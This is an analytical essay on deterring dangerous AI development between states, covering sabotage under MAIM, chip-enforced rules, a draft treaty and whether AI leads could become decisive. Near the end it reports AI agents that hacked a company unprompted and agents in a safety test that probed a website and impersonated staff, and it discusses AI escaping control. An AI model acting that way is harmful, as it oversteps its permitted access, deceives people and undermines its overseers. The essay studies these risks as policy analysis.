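A state would escalate its attacks in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at each step, and the attacking state can find out whether a milder attack is enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents, including Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear weapons work in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The main trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence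 recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

Suppose that, in the hacking example, a state whose attempt at a decisive act is sabotaged goes back to the 3 per period it gets under the ban. Its average payoff from trying is 8s + 3(1 − s), which is never less than 3, so it loses nothing by trying. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues made the similar point about MAIM that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote this point in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Sabotage can therefore deter an attempt only if making the attempt itself lowers the state's payoff. If the reduction is 10 at the outset, which is equivalent to 1 per period at δ = 0.9, the state complies when 5s is at most 1, so sabotage would have to stop at least 80%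 of attempts.

### The dispute over MAIM

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage could do this. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes three main objections.

The first problem concerns the red line. By the time AI systems run AI research on their own, a rival may have very little time to respond. The line is also blurred, because AI speeds up research gradually and a government can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to find out by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

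MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers track a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it, they can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips spread across many sites under different operators would be harder to destroy, and an operator that noticed an attack could switch off the power. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued more slowly.

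A short delay only slightly reduces the gain from a decisive act. At δ = 0.9, an act that is certain to succeed is worth 50 more than compliance, before the initial cost of 10. A six-month delay lowers the 50 to about 47, and only a delay of more than 15 years would lower it to 10. But a short delay could matter a great deal if the rival used it to catch up, since the leader in Gan's example starts only six months ahead.

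The third objection is that the stakes are too high. A government that expects either to dominate its rivals or to be at their mercy will accept poor odds of success. If sabotage can only delay that government, its rivals have to threaten much wider attacks, which means relying on deterrence by punishment again and increases the risk of war.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were probably only months apart, and whether governments would have the foresight to prepare for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney also argued that retaliation and attribution would be less reliable than in the nuclear case.

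Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. They don't think red lines need to be exact. They argue that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. (It's hard to know how much deterrence contributed to that.) In their view, a rival can learn from an early act of sabotage that it has crossed a line. They also think sabotage would work, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

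Proponents of MAIM say it needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because states act before an attack and the risk of sabotage deters no matter who carries it out. This is right about blocking a project, but anonymous sabotage can't also serve as a message. An engineer who finds a corrupted training run may blame a software fault, and a government that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country.

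Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is only about 25%, even though Delaney thinks the strategic logic is strong. These estimates are one analyst's guesses.

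MAIM also works only while projects remain easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But poor security also makes models easier to steal, so a rival or a criminal group could obtain a dangerous system.

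### Rules built into chips

States could agree to use chips that block a forbidden project instead of threatening the project. *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that share a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor, which can certify what the AI chip has been doing or stop it from doing certain things.

In a verification agreement, the chips only report on compliance. A government can break the rules at any time, but the others would find out and could immediately drop their own restraint. In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules, for instance by blocking the training of any model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. Changing the rules would require a cryptographic signature from every major state. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old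 one.

Aarne and Petrie compare the two designs by asking how much a state gains if it defects first. Suppose that continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth V, and losing it is worth nothing. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, cooperation is stable when

V(1 − c)p < 1.

With V at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe, c, at 10%, p has to be below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep p close to 50%, because the other side would start racing almost immediately. Their result depends heavily on V. In the hacking example, a decisive act yields 8 per period and compliance yields 3, so V is about 2.7. A p of 50% is then too high unless c exceeds 25%.

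They conclude that verification would probably be more stable than enforced rules in most cases, because it leaves every state free to respond. Under enforced rules, if one state secretly disabled the restrictions on its own chips, everyone else's chips would still obey them. That state could then refuse to sign any change that would release the others. If each update also needed its signature, it could let the old version expire and shut down the other states' chips. This would help it gain the kind of lasting strategic advantage that the rules were meant to prevent.

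Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signatories extend the current version, which would prevent the shutdown without releasing anyone from the rules. A state can also search for a flaw for years and defect only once it knows the flaw works. If the chance of someone finding one were 2% a year, it would be about 33% over twenty years.

If a brief violation could bring catastrophic damage or a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, enforced rules would be the more stable choice. With nearly immediate verification, the violation might have to succeed within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. The disabling strike would be such a violation, so the choice of chip depends partly on whether such a strike is possible.

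Blocking a decisive act beforehand also depends on whether a chip could recognise one. A chip can count the operations in a training run, but it may not be able to distinguish an attack on a foreign network from a test of one's own, because the same code can do both. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a chip in a drone, which could hardly tell whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

### A treaty with early deadlines

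MIRI would address unclear red lines by drawing them much earlier. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors could check these limits long before a dangerous system existed. They would not have to prove what a developer intended, because unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

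Under the draft, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council approves an inspection of a suspected site, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. When the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions but would let countries disrupt a project if necessary.

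A complaint followed by an inspection could take six days even if the council approved it at once. That is fast enough for a training run that lasts months, but too slow to stop a six-hour strike with an existing model. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of dangerous models would require more invasive measures than controlling their training. They want to stop development before such models exist.

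The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as it can veto a Security Council resolution. Each could still use its own intelligence services, and the draft forbids the other to interfere with lawful monitoring. But if one refused an inspection, the other would have much the same choices as under MAIM.

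An early line also forbids much that is probably harmless. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing power to train as the draft would allow. The limit would become less strict over time, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken about 240 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

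### Penalties paid in advance

Salizzoni and colleagues propose refundable deposits, which would also put the penalty in place beforehand. The hacking example shows how large a deposit would have to be to deter a decisive act.

At δ = 0.9 and the initial cost of 10, a strike with even odds is worth 5 more than compliance, and a strike that is certain to succeed is worth 40 more. A deposit equal to the gain deters the strike only if the attacker loses it even when the strike succeeds. If the attacker lost the deposit only when the strike failed, deterring the strike with even odds would require a deposit of 10, and no deposit would deter the strike that is certain to succeed.

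A deposit's deterrent effect depends on how much the refund is worth on the day of the strike. Salizzoni and colleagues assume that deposits earn no interest, which works well when the game ends soon. At δ = 0.9, a refund due in ten years is worth only 35% of its face value, so the deposit would have to be about 115 for the refund to be worth 40 now. Tying up that sum would cost a government about 75, whereas a permanent ban is worth only 20 more to it than no ban. Interest of about 11% a year would remove this cost. The deposit of 5 would be much easier to arrange, but it is enough only if the victim's defences already limit the strike's chance of success to 50% or less.

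### Why a declining state may attack first

Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, have studied why a state might attack a rival that has not yet harmed it. In a preventive war, a state that expects to become weaker attacks while it still has the advantage. Both sides might prefer a peaceful bargain, but the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later. This makes sabotage dangerous even if nobody has broken an agreement, since a government may act only because its rival is getting ahead.

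*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a model by Fearon in the laboratory. Two players, A and B, divide a resource worth 1 in each round. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. A fight reduces each player's payoff by 0.2, and the winner takes the whole resource in every later round. B has a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first round but only 30% afterwards, so it can expect much worse offers later.

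Suppose there is always a 0.7 chance of another round. If B fights at once, it can expect 0.7/0.3 − 0.2, or about 2.13 in total. If it accepts, it gets at most the whole resource in the first round and then 0.24 in each later round, which adds up to 1.56. A therefore has no offer that would prevent a fight. If the chance of another round is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.8 to B and accepting can be worth up to 1.07, so the players can reach a deal. In general, B fights whatever A offers if

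δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of fighting. With these numbers, the change comes at a δ of 0.5.

In Tingley's experiment, 36 students played with each of the two probabilities. Each student played 11 partners in turn, then played them all again. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer.

| Share of the resource offered to B | First time, 0.3 chance of another round | First time, 0.7 chance | Second time, 0.3 chance | Second time, 0.7 chance |
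|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

With all offers counted together, the students showed no difference in the first repetition. In the second, rejections rose from 51% to 63%, but the evidence for this increase is fairly weak (p = .08 in a one-sided test). The effect was clearer for offers of at least half, where rejections rose from 45% to 61% (p < .05), and clearest for offers of 0.7 or more (p < .01). Tingley attributes the larger differences in the second repetition to learning.

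The model predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. With a 0.3 chance of another round, A should have offered 0.73 and B should have accepted. The average offer the second time was only 0.63, which explains some of the rejections. But the students also turned down about a third of the offers of 0.7 or more, so some of them evidently fought for reasons the model leaves out.

Player A in this game could not slow its own rise. Governments could agree to slow theirs, for instance by capping training, and this would remove much of the rival's reason to attack. Tingley cites work by Chadefaux showing that the commitment problem can disappear if players can bargain over power itself. An agreement would have to include the countries furthest behind. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting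 its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### False alarms

A preventive attack may also hit a state that has complied. Suppose a rival attempts a breakout in 2% of years. The victim's intelligence services raise the alarm in 90% of those years, but also in 5% of the years without an attempt. Real alarms then occur in 1.8% of years and false ones in 4.9%, so only about 27% of alarms are real.

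Suppose also that the victim gets nothing after a successful breakout, and that attacking the project prevents the breakout but ends the ban. At δ = 0.9, attacking after a real alarm raises the victim's discounted payoff by 10, because it gets 1 per period instead of 0. Attacking after a false alarm lowers that payoff by 20, because the victim gets 1 per period instead of 3. The victim should therefore attack only if it is at least two-thirds sure the alarm is real, and an alarm that is right 27% of the time is far too unreliable.

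The victim might be able to stop the breakout with a milder step, such as closing an intruder's access or asking for an inspection. If that step did only 1 unit of harm when the alarm was false, the victim would need to be just 9% sure that the alarm was real. This is a good argument for an escalation ladder if the milder steps work. If they fail, the victim has used part of its response window and must consider harsher steps on much the same evidence.

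Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments would consider sabotage anyway. But preparing for sabotage can add to the danger, because a state that wants to disable a data centre at short notice may need hidden access to it in advance. A rival that finds malicious code there can't easily tell whether it is meant to stop one AI project or prepare a wider attack. If AI agents planted the code, the saboteur may also have broken the ban on hacking.

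### How much access prevention requires

Governments can reduce false alarms by collecting more evidence, but prevention then becomes much more intrusive than tracing an attack afterwards. Aarne and Petrie would put cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factories that make the security processors, and would take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. A state would need many compromised devices to train a forbidden model, but perhaps only one to smuggle an existing model out of the system.

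Scher and colleagues would extend monitoring to people. Their draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors from the United States and China inside some organisations. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so the task may be manageable. They concede that governments could abuse these powers, but think a race is more dangerous because it might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

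Chips that enforce rules create a similar risk. If each chip needed a government licence to run, officials could shut down a critic's computers as easily as a terrorist's. Aarne and Petrie would limit this risk by having chips accept a licence from any of several major states, so that no single government could disable a user's chips. They would also exempt personal devices. Chips that only report compliance don't give governments a new power to stop anyone's work.

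Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest places to open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow less invasive checks at sensitive sites like these to make their treaty more acceptable, but a government planning a disabling strike would probably prepare it there.

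## Which AI uses could be decisive or irreversible

Governments might open their military data centres to foreign inspectors to protect the forces that deter a war, but few would do so just to protect shipyard drawings. How much prevention an agreement needs therefore depends on which uses of AI could disable a rival or cause irreversible harm, and specialists disagree about which uses could.

### Four tests

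The most important test for a decisive or irreversible AI use is whether the victim can still punish the violator afterwards. The other tests are whether the violator gains something lasting, whether the victim can detect the act and respond before it is complete, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Harm may be impossible to undo even when the act benefits nobody.

The table applies these tests to seven uses. The answers are judgements, and several would change if AI systems became much more capable.

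| AI use | Can the victim still punish? | Does the violator gain something lasting? | Is there time to detect and stop it? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cyber intrusion | Yes | Rarely | Often not, but little is lost | Mostly, though copied files stay copied | Small violation |
| Influence operation | Yes, if its government still wants to | Perhaps until the next election | Often, since campaigns take weeks or months | Partly | Small violation |
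| Attack on a rival's retaliatory forces | No, if the attack succeeds | Yes, unless the victim can rebuild | Mainly during the preparation | Only if the forces recover quickly | Decisive act |
| Automated AI research that compounds a lead | At first, but perhaps not later | Disputed | Months or years, if outsiders can see it | Only while the lead is small | Possibly decisive |
| Use of a secret break in widely used cryptography | Yes, unless its command systems depend on the broken method | Until the victim changes its encryption | Rarely, since reading intercepted messages leaves no trace | Not for secrets already read | Serious, but rarely decisive |
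| Release of an engineered pathogen | Usually | Unlikely | Very little once it spreads | No | Irreversible harm |
| Self-spreading software, or AI that escapes control | Usually | Unlikely | Depends on how fast it spreads | Often for ordinary software, perhaps not for advanced AI | Possibly irreversible |

The answers for a use can change to those in another row. An influence operation normally leaves the victim's armed forces intact, but it could help a party into office that would never use them against the violator. Ordinary hacking can also become far more destructive. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from more than 100 companies saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, including on hospitals and water plants. Such attacks could kill people, which is irreversible, but a country with intact armed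 forces could still retaliate.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

Recent events suggest how valuable a secret break in cryptography would be. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had each discovered flaws in cryptographic algorithms on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, so the remedy is to switch to different algorithms. Suitable ones already exist, called post-quantum cryptography because they were designed to withstand quantum computers.

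The companies said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026), which had also assessed separate research by Anthropic on post-quantum cryptography, said it remained confident in those standards. The two companies have not named the weak algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

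The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Its chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

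Suppose a hostile government had made such a discovery first and kept it secret. It could read messages it had already intercepted. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. For a spy agency, this is better than copying the shipyard's drawings, because decrypting a stored message leaves nothing on the victim's machines. The chance of tracing the theft, q, could stay close to zero for years. Britain read many of Germany's encrypted messages in the Second World War, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s.

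However, the victim would still have its submarines and allies, and could use them if it found out. A broken algorithm becomes decisive only if it also lets the attacker forge orders or pass off malicious code as genuine in both the victim's command network and its backups.

The advantage also shrinks as the victim replaces its cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. US agencies have until 2035 to finish. A government that discovered the weaknesses in December 2026 might have about half a year to exploit them against the two companies, but up to nine years against the slowest American agencies.

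The discoveries also suggest that it is hard to be the only one who holds such a secret, since two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. In their statement, the companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

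AI has progressed quickly in this field. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The announcement about algorithms that protect the internet came just over four months later.

### How long an advantage has to last

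*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a state as having a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Deterrence by punishment can fail even when a state's advantage is much smaller than this.

In the hacking example, a successful attacker gets 8 per year instead of the 3 it gets under the ban. Suppose that an attack is certain to succeed and has no initial cost, but that the victim recovers after T years and then punishes the attacker permanently, leaving it with 1. The attacker's average payoff is 8 − 7δ^T, so it complies if

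3 ≥ 8 − 7δ^T.

This means δ^T has to be at least 5/7. At δ = 0.9, an attack is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts more than about 3.2 years. At δ = 0.5, just under six months is enough.

A seven-month advantage would therefore tempt only a government with a δ below about 0.56, if the victim recovers afterward. A more patient government would be tempted only if it could use those months to prevent the victim from ever recovering. Most of the dispute over AI is about whether a short lead could become a lasting one in this way.

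### The case that a small lead could grow

AI systems that can do AI research help build their successors, which may then do the research faster. Delaney expects that the first country to automate this work could turn a small lead into a large one. It could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and develop new weapons, while its economy and industry grew much faster than theirs. Delaney adds that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not by itself bring supremacy, which depends on the gap in capability.

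A constant lead in time can hide a growing gap of this kind. Suppose two countries start from the same level of AI capability, but the follower starts seven months later, and each takes a year to double its capability for the first time. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, depending on how long the later doublings take.

| Months since the leader started | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Each doubling takes a year | Each doubling takes 25% more time than the last |
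|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 53 | 8.6 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 59 | 640 | 1.50 | 1.23 |

The follower is seven months behind in every cell, but if research accelerates, the leader makes nine more doublings than the follower by month 59. The acceleration would have to end before month 60, when the formula gives infinite capability, and a shortage of chips or electricity might end it much earlier. The calculation also leaves out what the follower learns from the leader, which matters a lot in Gan's model of a pause.

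According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, the winner's monopoly would be close to endless and mutual nuclear deterrence would no longer restrain either side. The claim about deterrence holds only if the winner could neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this one of two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The other is that military capability jumps very quickly. If it improves gradually, rivals can build comparable systems or interfere with the leader's project before it is finished. They point out that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence because it would be decisive has to assume both conditions, though they do not claim that either will hold.

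Evidence that AI can take over research is mixed. The cryptographic discoveries show that it can contribute original results in a difficult field. But *Our latest work*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index of AI capabilities. AI could still speed up research a good deal, because a model can do that without replacing a whole employee.

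### How large the leads are

The known leads are short. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI took 93 days to match a proprietary American model with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

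Other measures compare scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), though the Chinese state owns that newspaper. These percentages are hard to interpret because when the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their rivals' scores will look close even if a harder test would separate them.

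AI capabilities can spread quickly because their cost falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a dangerous use of AI that cost $100 million today would cost about $7.7 million in a year and $590,000 in two years. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to ten-fold a year, which would still quickly reduce a cost advantage.

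These are prices for using an existing model. They help us estimate how soon many people could afford a capability once a model that has it is on sale or has been stolen, but they are much less useful for estimating how soon a rival could train its own. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because the leaders' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

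There are other reasons to think that the usual figures make leads look too small:

- Developers can tune a model to published tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag of open models at four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones.
- The gap may be wider in the skills that matter most for an attack. In a British and American government test of hacking ability in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.
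- China has fewer of the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. If AI systems do most of the research, the country with more chips can run more of them.
- All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. The companies found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released, so a leader's real advantage may be larger than anyone outside can measure.

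Even so, a lead of about a year would be much shorter than the 3.2 years in the example. The leader would have to use it to hold its rival back for longer.

### Slow adoption and surviving nuclear forces

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone could do this quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. If they are right about persuasion, that would limit what an influence operation could achieve.

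If they are right, a country seven months ahead would lose its lead long before it had rebuilt its armed forces around AI. The argument is strong for factories, submarines and military doctrine, but it applies much less to software, because an AI system that finds a weakness in a network can exploit it without any physical rebuilding. The cryptographic discoveries did not depend on slow adoption by the public, although fixing the weaknesses does. A government that expected a decisive advantage might also accept risks that no hospital or airline would.

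Nuclear weapons are a more basic obstacle. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a large arsenal before its rival noticed and intervened. Delaney concludes that speculative attacks, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers, would probably leave some weapons usable, perhaps dozens.

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is about 5%. To have a 90% chance of disabling them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97% for each weapon. These odds assume that the attacker cannot disable many weapons at once by blocking launch orders.

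Patell and Guest similarly argue that an attacker would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which depends on many difficult technical conditions holding at once. They cite a forthcoming study in which Coates considers a decisive advantage from AI unlikely for this reason.

On present evidence, a lead in AI research does not give a country a lasting strategic advantage over a nuclear power. This conclusion is weaker for smaller countries, because many of them have neither nuclear weapons nor a firm promise of protection from a state that has them. It could also change if AI research accelerated sharply. Patell and Guest add that a country may go to war to stop a rival's AI project even if the advantage it fears is impossible, so an agreement also has to address what governments believe.

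### Harm that nobody can contain

A government that releases an engineered pathogen is unlikely to spare its own population. The victims' armed forces would probably survive and still be able to punish it. Governments therefore have much less incentive to release a pathogen than to disable a rival's forces. But deterrence has to work every time, because nobody can undo a release.

An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 closely resembled one from about 1950. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, though researchers still disagree about its origin. The strain spread around the world, benefited nobody, and circulated until another strain replaced it in 2009.

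The NotPetya attack of 2017 was easier to trace. Russian military hackers released self-spreading software against Ukraine, and it also disabled companies in many other countries, including some in Russia. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions a month later. The attack left its victims fully able to punish Russia, and the companies eventually rebuilt their systems, but they lost billions of dollars.

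AI systems can also cause harm that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. Epoch AI reported that in October, AI agents taking part in another organisation's safety test probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. People contained both incidents. A more capable system that could copy itself and resist removal would be much harder to contain.

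Punishment can give governments a reason to be careful, even though it cannot deter an accident directly. Suppose that a risky AI system is worth 1 a year to the country that runs it, and has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs ten countries, including the owner, 50 each. The owner expects to lose 0.5 a year, so it runs the system, although the ten countries together expect to lose 5. If the other countries were certain to trace the catastrophe to the owner and fine it another 50, its expected loss would rise to 1, which equals its gain. If they had only a 50% chance of tracing it, the fine would have to be 100.

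A penalty imposed after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent when the owner underestimates the risk. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 1% would expect to lose only 0.1 a year, even if it were sure to be fined 50 afterward. The fine would have to be 950 to deter it. A penalty also deters little if the catastrophe would destroy most of what the country values or leave other countries too damaged to impose it.

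Falling prices make it harder for one country to keep a lead, but they also allow more countries, companies and small groups to cause irreversible harm. If each of 200 actors with a dangerous capability has a 0.1% chance a year of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18% a year. Many of the 200 would not be governments, and some would have no trade or territory to threaten.

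A country that tries to gain a lasting advantage may also cause uncontainable harm by mistake. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat a superpower's military would threaten its own developer too if the developer lost control of it. They think loss of control is most likely when capabilities grow extremely fast, which a decisive advantage also requires. A leading country that accepts this argument has a reason to hold back regardless of what its rivals can do afterwards.

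### Findings that would settle the dispute

The argument about compounding research depends on whether each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Developers could measure this by keeping the number of chips constant and tracking how much faster their research goes as AI does more of it. The case for a lasting advantage would become much stronger if doubling times kept shrinking for several years, and weaker if extra AI researchers mostly waited for chips and experiments. If two countries stayed seven months apart while the gap in their capabilities widened, that would be a warning sign outsiders could see.

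Better measurements of the leads would also help. Independent testers could compare unreleased models on private tasks, including hacking. Another measure is how long Chinese researchers take to find the same cryptographic weaknesses without help. If they took a few months, that would suggest that even a secret AI discovery gives only a brief advantage, though governments may never learn when a rival found the weaknesses.

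The most useful evidence about nuclear forces would come from governments that let their best AI systems attack copies of their own command networks. If exploiting one weakness disabled every means of sending orders, a disabling strike would be a real possibility. If the tests kept finding unrelated weaknesses that each affected a single system, the forces would probably survive. Governments would keep the results secret and have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models.

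Assessing uncontainable harm requires different evidence, because the size of anyone's lead hardly matters. Exercises could show whether health services and network operators can find and isolate cases faster than new ones appear. Where they can't, stronger penalties would not make up for the lack of containment after a release.

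## Whether punishing smaller violations can prevent a decisive one

A government that wanted to disable its rival's forces with AI would probably have to break the agreement several times first. It might steal network diagrams from a defence contractor, enter the command network through a supplier, map the backup links and hide code in each of them. The victim would still have its forces during these preparations, so it could punish every breach it caught and shut the intruder out. Punishment might therefore prevent a decisive act even if nobody could punish one that succeeded. Sceptics doubt that enough of the preparations would be visible, or that the victim would act on what it saw.

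### How small chances of detection add up

Suppose a strike needs n preparatory steps and the victim catches each one with probability p, independently of the others. Catching a step means finding it, establishing who took it and stopping the operation. The attacker finishes uncaught with probability (1 − p)^n. With ten steps, this probability is 35% if p is 0.1 and 11% if p is 0.2.

In the hacking example, a state gets 3 per period under the ban, 8 if a strike succeeds and 1 if it fails. If any attempt also lowers the state's payoff by 10 at the outset, which at δ = 0.9 is equivalent to 1 per period, the expected payoff from an attempt is 8s + (1 − s) − 1, or 7s, per period, where s is the chance of success. A complying state is tempted only if s is above 3/7, or 43%. If a strike always succeeds once it is ready, and a state caught preparing one gets 1, as it would after a failed strike,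 then s is the chance of finishing the preparations uncaught. With ten steps, either value of p deters a complying state.

| Preparatory steps | Chance of finishing uncaught, p = 0.1 | Chance of finishing uncaught, p = 0.2 | Lowest p that deters a complying state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 16% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 8% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 4% |

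With ten steps, the victim needs to catch only 8% of them, not much more than the 5.6% that deters a single shipyard theft. If a state that is caught early avoids the initial cost, the limit on s falls to 1/3, and a p of 0.1 is slightly too low.

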